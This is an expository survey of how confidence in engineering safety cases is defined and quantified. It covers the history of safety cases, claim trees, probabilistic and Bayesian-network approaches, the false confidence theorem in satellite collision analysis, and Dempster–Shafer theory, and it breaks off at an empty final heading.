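# Confidence in a safety case: what it means and why it has no agreed definition

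## Safety cases and the question of how far to believe them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system's developer or operator writes it, and an assessor, often a regulator, reads it and decides whether the system may go into service. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other properties. Confidence in a safety case is, roughly, how far the argument and evidence justify believing its conclusion. Specialists agree that this confidence matters, but they have not agreed on an exact definition.

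*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explained why the definition needs its qualifying words. Nobody can reach absolute safety, so the developer has to show that the system is safe enough by some standard of tolerable risk. Almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting (Kelly's example is a house brick), so the developer also has to specify the setting. Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, also wanted safety cases to combine argument with evidence. Many of the safety cases Kelly had reviewed contained many pages of failure analysis but very little on how the analysis bore on safety, so readers had to guess at the argument.

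### Where safety cases came from

Until the 1970s, British law mostly prescribed which precautions employers had to take. A committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that this was not working. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, explain that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and took so long to make that they were often out of date by the time they applied. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set goals instead and left the people who create a risk to work out how to control it. That same year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy prompted a European directive. From 1984, according to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to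 produce a written report on the major accidents that could happen at their sites and their measures against them.

The nuclear industry had started earlier, and *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice there to the 1950s. The offshore oil industry adopted it late, after fire and explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the first, which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* made this law, and most of them came into force in May 1993.

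These rules required more than the onshore ones had. Barrell (1992), who headed the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, pointed out in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that an onshore report only had to give information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it had taken, or would take, measures to reduce the risks to people to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable. The HSE then had to accept or refuse the case.

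HSE's guidance to inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, defines "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove". Inspectors use their professional judgement when they accept a case, and their acceptance does not certify that the installation is safe. The guidance lists grounds on which inspectors can find a case deficient, but it has no scale for how far they should believe a case they accept.

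Safety cases spread from there to the railways, to British defence procurement from the mid-1990s, to cars, and in the United States to some medical devices, such as infusion pumps. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people, something very like a safety case became compulsory for higher-risk residential buildings in Britain. But Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases make systems safer than spending the same money in other ways would. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries and noted the criticism that safety cases had at times encouraged a "tick-box" approach to safety. Wilkinson, who otherwise thought well of the system, had seen well-run installations submit poor safety cases and poor installations submit cases that made conditions look better than they were.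 An assessor therefore still has to decide whether to believe a safety case, even if it is well written.

### Claims, reasoning and evidence as a tree

In the 1990s, researchers at York and at the safety consultancy Adelard gave safety cases the form that most of the literature now assumes. They built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue in practice, and they drew the argument as a diagram. Their work produced two notations, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Both put the top-level claim, which is the conclusion of the whole case, at the top of the diagram. The subclaims that help to support it go beneath, and each may be divided again until a claim is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

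Kelly's worked example concerns the control system of an industrial press. The top-level claim is that the system's logic is free of faults. Two arguments support it, one based on the system's safety requirements and the other on the software hazards the engineers had identified. One subclaim is that the press can close unintentionally, past its point of no return, only if a component fails. A fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an event) and test results support that subclaim, so it does not need to be divided further.

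Real trees are much bigger. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the elements in six published cases, including one for a machine protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a ventilator. The cases averaged about 370 elements, including 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. Most of the rest were recorded doubts about the argument. An assessor can check every element in a case that size and still not know how far to believe the case as a whole.

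An invented example is easier to handle. Suppose that a company wants to run a small delivery robot on the pavements of a town. Its top-level claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for that use. The engineers have listed two hazards, a hazard being a state of the system that can lead to harm, and for each they have a treatment, which is whatever removes the hazard or lowers its risk. The tree has three subclaims:

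| Subclaim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have identified every hazard that matters | Records of the hazard analysis | 0.90 |
| The emergency stop adequately treats collision | Braking tests | 0.95 |
| The thermal cut-off adequately treats battery fire | Overheating tests | 0.98 |

The figures are illustrative and look more informative than they are. There is no agreement on what a number such as 0.90 would mean if an engineer wrote it beside a claim in a real safety case.

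### Confidence in a claim and the risk that the claim describes

Suppose the engineers spell out "adequately" as a failure rate and claim that the emergency stop fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the occasions when the robot needs it. The one in 10,000 describes a risk, and the 0.95 beside the stop describes how well the company's argument and evidence support the claim about that risk. The 0.95 is not the chance that the stop will work, nor is the remaining 0.05 the chance of a collision. If the claim is false, the stop might fail once in 9,000 occasions, which would hardly matter, or once in ten.

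Risk and confidence can change independently. Another thousand successful braking tests would raise confidence in the claim without making the robot any less dangerous. If the engineers fitted a better but untested brake, risk and confidence might both fall. Engineers can also be very confident that a risk is high, for instance that a cheap brake fails one time in ten. In *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, Stroud (2026) of Adelard distinguishes between how dependable a system is and how dependable the claim about its dependability is. Stroud also cites the international standard for assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. That definition makes confidence the purpose of assurance, but it gives no way to determine how much confidence a given set of grounds justifies.

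### Two standard doubts

The two obvious worries for an assessor reading the robot's safety case are whether the developers have identified all the hazards and whether the treatment of each hazard is effective. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses these as its opening examples of uncertainty in a safety argument. They correspond closely to the two things that Barrell said an offshore operator must demonstrate.

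Doubt about a treatment at least has a place in the tree, because the assessor can point to the emergency stop and ask for more evidence. Guiochet and colleagues divide such doubt further, into whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate to the claim. The robot's braking tests are not trustworthy if somebody recorded the distances wrongly. Even if the records are accurate, tests done only on dry ground provide little evidence about braking on a wet pavement.

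The tree has no box for a hazard the developers missed. For example, the treatment for one hazard might create another if the robot brakes so sharply that a cyclist behind runs into it. If none of the engineers thought of this, the tree would look the same as if the danger did not exist. This makes the completeness claim, that the developers have found every hazard that matters, unusually hard to support. The rest of the argument depends on that claim, because even perfect treatments for collision and battery fire would not protect the cyclist.

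Both doubts involve what philosophers and statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world. For example, the company can estimate how often a child steps in front of the robot, but studying the robot will not reveal whether one will do so on its next trip. Uncertainty about whether the list of hazards is complete is epistemic. The list is either complete or not, so the 0.90 can only describe somebody's knowledge or evidence. The emergency stop involves both kinds of uncertainty, since each use of the brake carries some chance of failure and the engineers do not know precisely what that chance is.

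The distinction matters to the dispute because some researchers hold that ordinary probability does not represent it clearly. According to Guiochet and colleagues, this is a common justification for using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that represents ignorance as a separate quantity.

### Defining, estimating and propagating confidence

Guiochet and colleagues separated three problems that are easily confused. The first is defining confidence formally, so that some fact about the evidence, or about a reasonable person's beliefs, makes 0.90 right and 0.80 wrong. The second is estimating confidence in a particular case. The third is propagation, which means calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in the claims and evidence beneath it. Their paper dealt mainly with definition, using a model of belief, and propagation, using a network calculation. They called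 the whole matter "an important and open issue".

A poor definition of confidence undermines the answers to the other problems. If two engineers both write 0.90 beside the completeness claim, but one means a probability and the other means that the hazard analysis was thorough, they agree only on the number. No formula can then combine it sensibly with the 0.95 and the 0.98.

Confidence can be hard to estimate even when it is clearly defined. Braking tests produce counts of successes and failures, but it is much less obvious what to count to support the completeness claim, and in practice that figure would probably come from expert judgement. Large arguments need many such judgements. Diemert and Weber modelled three current methods on a case of roughly 350 elements and estimated that an analyst would have to make between 390 and 735 decisions, depending on the method, even with software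 supplying sensible defaults.

How confidence should propagate is still an open question, eleven years after Guiochet and colleagues called it one. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, observe that GSN leaves it to expert judgement whether a claim needs all of its subclaims or only one of them. The claim about the robot needs all three of its subclaims, but a robot with two separate braking systems might need only one of the two to work, and a sensible rule would have to treat that part of the tree differently. Herd and colleagues propose rules, but several of these assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. They concede that this assumption often fails in practice, for example when several measurements come from the same data.

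Practitioners work without a settled definition. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Most relied on review by colleagues, checklists and deliberately raising objections to the argument. They preferred these qualitative methods and had misgivings about numerical ones. The sample came from the researchers' own professional contacts and may not represent the field, but the interviews suggest that numerical measures of confidence are more common in research papers than in engineering practice.

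### Five positions

Each of the main views on what confidence is, or what to do about it, can be stated in terms of the robot's completeness claim.

- Confidence is a probability: the 0.90 is a degree of belief that the list of hazards is complete, which leaves 0.10 for the belief that it is not.
- Confidence is belief that leaves room for ignorance: the evidence supports completeness to the extent of 0.90, and some or all of the remaining 0.10 counts neither for the claim nor against it.
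- Confidence grows as developers remove doubts: they look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, and a record of nine resolved out of ten tells the assessor more than a probability would.
- Confidence comes from a sound argument that new information would not overturn: what matters is whether the reasoning is valid, the premises are true and no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.
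- Nobody should calculate confidence until somebody has tested the methods: Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed twelve proposed techniques, concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

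## Confidence as the probability that the claim is true

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim as a subjective probability, meaning a person's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Much of the work behind this position comes from a group at City, University of London. Three of its members, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, argued in *Confidence* (2007) that assessing a risk properly requires putting a number on confidence, and that the number should be a probability.

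### Why probability

Probability has rules that other scales of confidence lack. An engineer who is 0.90 sure that the robot's list of hazards is complete must be 0.10 sure that it is not. The engineer's confidence that both the list is complete and the emergency stop works cannot exceed their confidence that the list is complete. Bayes' theorem determines how much new evidence should change the belief. A standard argument for these rules is that someone whose beliefs break them would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bloomfield and colleagues add the practical reason that probability lets an assessor combine test data with expert judgement consistently.

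Words such as "high" have no such rules, and people read them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, whose planners understood "fair chance" differently. They also concede that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

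Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, describe a licensing decision that lacked such numbers. The main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, relied on software and was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times the reactor needed it. In the early 1990s the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that. But it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, how confident the regulators needed to be, or what anyone should do about the remaining doubt.

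With a probability, an assessor can include that doubt in the estimate of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula, in which P is the probability that the safety case is correct:

overall risk = P × (risk if the case is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose that the only doubt about the robot is whether the list of hazards is complete. The chance of a serious injury in a year is 1 in 10,000 if the list is complete and 1 in 100 if it is not. With P at 0.90, the overall chance is about 1 in 900. Halving the danger from the known hazards would hardly change that. Further hazard analysis that found nothing new and raised P to 0.99 would reduce the overall chance to about 1 in 5,000. The figures are invented, but a company could not make this comparison if it described its confidence only as "high".

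### A bound and a doubt

The claim about the robot's emergency stop already contains a probability, a bound of one in 10,000 (y = 0.0001) on how often the stop fails. The engineers' 95% confidence in the claim leaves a doubt of x = 0.05 about whether that bound holds. Both numbers matter when estimating how likely the stop is to fail.

Bishop and colleagues had seen safety engineers deal with the doubt informally. The engineers argued that if they were 99% confident that a system failed less than once in 100,000 uses, they could safely treat it as certain that it failed less than once in 1,000. The factor of 100 between the two rates was meant to make up for the 1% of doubt.

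To test this reasoning, take an expert who will say only that the failure probability is below y with confidence 1 − x. The expert's overall probability that the system will fail on its next use is an average over all the values that the failure probability might have, weighted by how strongly the expert believes in each. The worst case consistent with what the expert said makes each part of that average as large as possible:

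1. With probability 1 − x the claim is true. The highest failure probability that it allows is y, so this part adds (1 − x) × y.
2. With probability x the claim is false. The system might then fail every time, so this part adds x × 1.

The sum is (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy. For 99% confidence in a bound of 0.00001, x is 0.01 and y is 0.00001, so the sum is about 0.01. The engineers wanted to treat one in 1,000 as certain, but from their beliefs they can guarantee only about one in 100.

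| What the expert believes | Doubt (x) | Bound (y) | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% confident of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 uses | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |
| 95% confident of fewer than 1 in 10,000 (the robot's stop) | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |
| 99.91% confident of fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| 99.9% confident that the system never fails | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0010 |

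The doubt is usually much larger than the bound, so it largely determines the result. Even if the engineers in the first row tightened their bound to one in a billion, the worst case would still be about one in 100. To support a requirement of one in 100,000 this way, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a bound stricter than the requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that real experts were unlikely to express such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

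The guarantee follows from the expert's beliefs, so if the expert is overconfident, the true chance of failure can be higher than guaranteed. It also covers only the next use. Bishop and colleagues warn against simply reusing the figure to work out the chance of surviving many uses, because a different pattern of belief may be the worst case for many uses.

They considered the result too conservative to be useful by itself. One remedy is to run the system and apply a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which lowers the worst-case chance of failure as uses without failure accumulate. Another is to limit how often the system could fail if the claim is false. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at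 most once in 1,000. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times higher than the one in a billion claimed, but far lower than the worst case of one in 100 without the limit.

Strigini (2025) calls such limits "backup claims" in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, and thinks they explain why regulators like to see evidence that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. If the robot's engineers could show that the stop fails at most once in 100 uses even if their main claim is wrong, the worst case would fall from about 0.05 to about 0.0006.

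Doubt raises the estimated risk under milder assumptions too. The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into levels, and for functions that a system seldom needs, level 2 means a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an expert whose most likely figure was 3 in 1,000. The true figure could not be below zero but could be many times higher than 3 in 1,000, so the average rose as the expert became less sure. Once confidence in level 2 or better dropped below about 67%, the average moved into the band for level 1, which is less safe. The model supports assessors' existing habit of treating a system as level 1 when the evidence pointed to level 2 but left them uncertain.

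### Probabilities inside and outside the argument

The bound on the emergency stop is part of the claim, so the company has to support it with evidence, in this case from braking tests. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call a probability that is part of a claim an internal probability. An external probability is an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, and is not part of the argument. The completeness claim contains no number, so its 0.90 is external. The emergency stop claim has both an internal probability of one in 10,000 and an external probability of 0.95.

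Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare an external probability to a weather forecaster's record. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next one. The paper also points out that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The same evidence may support only low confidence in the very strong claim that a system poses no risk at all, but much higher confidence in the claim that serious harm has at most some stated probability.

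Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the developer put any probability that matters to the decision in the top-level claim and argue for it there. They expect external figures to be much more approximate. A developer can also get a number indirectly, by following a standard that associates a level of rigour with a failure rate. For example, the most demanding level of the aviation software standard DO-178C is associated with a failure probability of one in a billion. The number is reliable only to the extent that following the standard achieves the rate.

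### The argument as a Bayesian network

External confidence in a top-level claim usually has to come from many smaller judgements. A Bayesian network can combine them in a diagram where each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow is a dependence. Every node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes whose arrows point to it. When someone enters a new fact, software recalculates the probabilities for the other nodes.

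Denney, Pai and Habli, in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, built such a network for part of the safety case of an experimental NASA drone. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air. They listed the sources of doubt, such as the calibration of the air sensor, the formula in the specification and the proof that the software implements it. Each became a node with five levels, from very low to very high confidence. They took a 90% figure for the calibration from wind tunnel experiments and relied on the judgement of the proving software's developers for the proof. The middle nodes took a weighted average of the ones below, and a final node called "Claim Accepted" gave the overall result.

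Denney and colleagues' method puts measurements and opinions on one scale, but it produces a probability distribution over levels of confidence, which is not obviously the probability that the claim is true. They listed what someone would still have to justify, including the starting figures, the weights and the assumptions about which doubts are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby object to the drone network's structure because it copies the tree of claims, which does not show how subclaims depend on each other. They consider this dependence the main reason to use a network. In their example, the software and the method of judging its test results come from the same specification, so one error in the specification can produce both faulty software and a test that fails to catch the fault. A program cannot work out this dependence from the tree, so somebody who understands the system has to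 draw the network's arrows.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, point out that a network also needs probabilities for cases where a subclaim is false. For example, engineers would have to estimate how likely the robot is to be acceptably safe if they have missed a hazard. It might still be safe, because the hazard might be trivial, but it is hard to see what evidence could supply the number. If the engineers' estimate is too high, the network can give high confidence in safety even when a crucial subclaim is false. Nešić and colleagues avoid this estimate by leaving those cases out of the sum, so their method gives only a lower limit on belief.

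### Finding the weak point

A network can be useful even if nobody trusts its final figure. In a sensitivity analysis, an engineer changes one input at a time and sees how much confidence in the top-level claim changes. If we assume for simplicity that the robot's three figures are independent, multiplying them gives 0.84. Certainty about the thermal cut-off would raise this to 0.86, certainty about the emergency stop to 0.88, and certainty about the list of hazards to 0.93, so the company should work on the hazard list first.

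Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, extended the method to problems that affect several branches of the tree at once. They had come across a safety case in which someone found, after its release, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. That cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, in many branches. They therefore labelled each item of evidence with details such as who wrote it, who approved it and when.

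They tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. Their program detected that one person had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. It then reduced confidence in everything else that person had approved, which was almost all the verification reports, and confidence in the top-level claim fell by about 68%. An assessor could have missed this problem even after reading every branch of the tree.

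Hobbs and colleagues treat the confidence figures as starting points and look at ratios between results rather than absolute values. This makes errors in the figures less serious, but they can still change which part of the case appears weakest. If the completeness claim had started at 0.96 instead of 0.90, the emergency stop would have been the robot's weakest point. A ranking of weak points also cannot establish whether the robot is safe enough to use.

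### Whose probability, and what would make it correct

People who see the same evidence can assign different subjective probabilities to a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge a safety function in a nuclear case study. The experts heard a presentation, could ask for more information and had a chance to discuss their decisions. Three gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it reached level 2 or better, although their average failure probability was 0.01, on the boundary with level 1. Both groups could have followed the rules of probability, so those rules cannot show which group was right.

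Some of this disagreement may be about what the claim means. Nešić and colleagues complain that earlier methods never defined what it meant for a claim to be true or for evidence to support it, so experts' figures were not comparable. For example, one of the robot's engineers might think a hazard "matters" if it could injure someone once in a century, and another might not. Their figures for completeness would then be about different claims. A better definition would remove that problem, but people who agree on the meaning can still disagree about the probability.

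Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer assessors to reach a consensus by rational methods. That is a sensible way to choose a number for a decision, particularly since the developer has an interest in a high one and the pedestrians who bear the risk have no say, but a group can still agree on the wrong number. Barrett and colleagues, who were studying safety cases for advanced AI, tried using language models in place of the experts so that other people could reproduce the estimates. This helps, but a reproducible estimate can still be too high.

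For some claims, the evidence nearly determines the probability. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a system works 4,602 times in a row, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This assumes that the tests represent real use and that the testers would notice every failure. When those assumptions are in doubt, the probability also depends on expert judgement.

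There is no similar calculation for whether a list of hazards is complete. The best available check is probably the one used for forecasts, which is whether about nine in ten of the completeness claims that engineers rated at 0.90 turn out to be true. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Such a record would provide some evidence for the number, but it would take a long time to build because a missed hazard may not be discovered for years and it is unclear which past systems are similar enough to a delivery robot to count.

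### Strong evidence and high starting beliefs

The probability a person gives a claim after seeing the evidence depends partly on what they believed beforehand. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software example, the specification has a 99% chance of being right. If it is right, the software has a 99% chance of being correct; if the specification is wrong, the chance is 50%. Belief that the software is correct therefore starts at about 98.5% and rises to 99.49% after the software passes its tests, which looks like strong support.

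The tests in this example were poor, because faulty software passes them 33% of the time and correct software 98.5% of the time. An assessor who began undecided, at 50%, would reach only about 75% after the same result. Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the input figures, but they recognise the problem as general. They had already argued in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that a high probability is not enough to accept a claim, because the evidence must also discriminate between the claim and its negation.

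A high starting belief can be justified. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that no feasible amount of testing could show that an airliner's software is safe enough if the assessors knew nothing else about it. The assessors need good reasons, from the way the engineers designed and checked the software, to believe beforehand that it has few or no critical faults. But the final probability does not show how much of it came from the starting belief and how much from the evidence. If the robot's engineers were already 0.88 sure that their list was complete, they would reach 0.90 with records only about 1.2 times as likely under a complete list as under an incomplete one. Engineers who started at 0.30 would need records 21 times as likely.

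Probability theory can express this difference, because an assessor can ask for the starting belief and the ratio as well as the result. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to judge the strength of evidence separately, and calculate a probability only for arguments they have already accepted as sound. For the completeness claim, the ratio may be uncomfortably close to one, since records that missed the cyclist behind the robot would probably look much like complete ones.

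## Confidence as belief that leaves room for ignorance

An engineer might give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the robot's list of hazards is complete because two equally careful reviews reached opposite conclusions. Another engineer might give it 0.5 because nobody has reviewed the list at all. A reader who sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. Some researchers conclude that a single probability is the wrong measure of confidence, and that ignorance should have its own number.

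The difference affects what the company should do next, because a first review could change the second engineer's mind completely, while a third would probably change the first engineer's mind much less.

Bayesians reply, correctly, that a full description of a belief includes how it would change with new information, so probability theory can represent the difference between an informed estimate and a guess. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both think there is an 80% chance of rain. Alice has read a good forecast and Bob is guessing. If Bob reads the forecast, his figure may change a lot, but Alice's already takes it into account. The 80% does not show this difference, so the reply does not help an assessor who sees only one figure beside each claim.

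Other critics object to probability itself, particularly additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to one. Under that rule, anyone with little belief in a danger must have a lot of belief in safety, even if they know almost nothing.

### Satellites that look safer when the data get worse

*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows how this can go wrong in spaceflight. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, analysts use tracking data to calculate the probability that they will collide. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, who worked on collision warnings for NASA, report in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (2019) that operators typically move a satellite if the probability is at least one in 10,000.

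In a simplified version of the calculation, R is the combined radius of the two satellites, and σ is the standard deviation of the tracking error in each direction. If the best estimate is a direct hit, then:

probability of collision = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²)

| Tracking error (σ) | Probability of collision | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One third of R | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| Equal to R | 0.393 | 0.607 |
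| 10 times R | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 100 times R | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

The best estimate is a direct hit in every row, and any other estimate would make a collision look less likely. So when the tracking error is 10 times the combined radius, the analysts will always be at least 99.5% confident of a miss, even if the satellites are on course to collide. Once the error is more than about 71 times the combined radius, no tracking data could raise the collision probability to one in 10,000.

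Analysts call this effect probability dilution. Tracking error is epistemic, so a worse radar does not move the satellites or make a direct hit less likely. The effect would make sense if the satellites' thrusters were pushing them about at random, because that would change their paths.

Balch and colleagues proved the false confidence theorem, which applies to any method that represents beliefs about a continuous quantity, such as the distance between the satellites, with a probability distribution that has no infinitely high peaks. Whatever the true value is, there is a false statement to which the method will assign a probability as close to 1 as we like, in as large a share of data sets as we like. The proof uses a tiny interval around the true value. Because the interval is so small, the distribution puts almost no probability on it and nearly all on the false statement that the value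 lies outside it.

Put this way, the theorem sounds less alarming. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared it to drawing a very small circle around a bullet hole and pointing out that, before the shot, everyone would have expected the bullet to land outside the circle. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, also calls some cases trivial. The theorem matters only when somebody might act on the false statement, such as "the satellites will miss".

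Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the worst cases of false confidence involve a quantity calculated from several others, such as a product or ratio. In one simulation, they estimated the product of two unknown numbers from a single measurement of each. The true product was 10, but in almost every simulated data set the method gave less than a 50% chance that it was between 4 and 16. They blame additivity, which "does not leave room for ignorance".

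In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) fixed the satellite calculation without giving up additivity. The standard calculation starts by treating every relative position as equally likely, which favours large distances because most positions are far from a collision. Cunen and colleagues worked directly with the distance and required the stated confidence to match how often the method was right. In simulations where the satellites were barely on course to collide, their method gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of cases. For one set of measurements, the standard method put the chance of collision at about 5%, while theirs gave 22% confidence in a collision.

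Their guarantee covers only statements that the distance lies in some interval. According to Martin, a method that protected every statement from false confidence would have to be imprecise, meaning it would sometimes give a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Whether the low probability is a mistake

Collisions between satellites are rare, so a Bayesian can say that someone who knows nothing about two particular satellites should think they are unlikely to collide. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can safely predict that their ticket will not win.

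A Bayesian can also blame the starting assumption. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, accept that treating all relative positions as equally likely may be a reasonable description of ignorance, but doubt that it describes how often satellites pass each other at each distance. Taken literally, this assumption implies near certainty, before anyone looks at the data, that there will be no collision. The resulting collision probability may therefore be defensible as a belief but misleading as a long-run frequency. Morris and colleagues estimated that the usual threshold would have detected, on average, 71%, 70% and 39% of direct hits for three NASA satellites between 2021 and 2024.

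NASA's analysts know about the problem and still use the probability. Hejduk and colleagues illustrate the problem with two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, we have good reason to think they are not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but we have learned nothing about these particular cars. When poor data produce a low probability of collision, Hejduk and colleagues label the result "No Conclusion" instead of "Safe".

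They nevertheless recommend leaving the satellite where it is. Manoeuvres carry risks too, and by their estimate about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept a great deal of unknown risk. The more cautious rules also create much more work for operators. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) examined one that requires a manoeuvre whenever the region of uncertainty around the satellites' relative position includes a collision. For satellites 600 to 800 kilometres up, it would have raised 75 to 90 alerts per spacecraft per year, compared with one or two under the usual threshold.

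This argument is reasonable for satellites, but it depends on what happens by default. NASA wants good evidence before it moves a satellite, so "no conclusion" means doing nothing. An assessor of a safety case wants good evidence before the system goes into service, so "no conclusion" should mean the robot stays in the warehouse. The assessor therefore needs to know whether a risk looks low because the company investigated it or because the company knows very little.

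### Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster developed in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, does not require belief to be additive. Guiochet and colleagues explain it with an indicator light that is either on or off. An observer has one unit of belief to distribute, and may put some of it on "on or off", which commits it to neither state. For example, the observer might put 0.2 on "on", 0.5 on "off" and 0.3 on "on or off".

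The belief in a state is the amount committed to it, so the belief that the light is on is 0.2. The theory also defines plausibility, which is everything not committed to the opposite state. The plausibility that the light is on is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. For "off", the belief is 0.5 and the plausibility is 0.8. The two beliefs add up to only 0.7, because the observer does not know enough to commit the remaining 0.3.

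An observer who had not seen the light would leave the whole unit uncommitted, so each state would have a belief of zero and a plausibility of one. An observer with strong but evenly balanced evidence would instead commit 0.5 to each. An analyst with very poor tracking data is closer to the first observer, and could have little belief that two satellites will collide and little belief that they will miss.

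Dempster also gave a rule for combining evidence from independent sources. Suppose a second observer puts 0.6 on "on" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The rule multiplies each of the first observer's amounts by each of the second's:

1. "On" gets 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38.
2. "Off" gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.
3. "On or off" gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
4. The remaining 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 is conflict, because the first observer's "off" contradicts the second's "on".

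The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining amounts so that they add up to one. This gives about 0.54 for "on", 0.29 for "off" and 0.17 uncommitted. These figures don't show that the observers disagreed, which an assessor would probably want to know.

Suppose the company tested the robot's emergency stop only on dry ground, and in one test the robot stopped later than it should have. An assessor might commit 0.70 to the claim that the stop is adequate and 0.05 to its negation, and leave 0.25 uncommitted because nobody has tested the robot in the rain. The belief in the claim is then 0.70 and its plausibility is 0.95. The engineers wrote 0.95 beside this claim in their safety case. If they meant belief, they had strong evidence for the claim, but if they meant plausibility, they had merely found little evidence against it.

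### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

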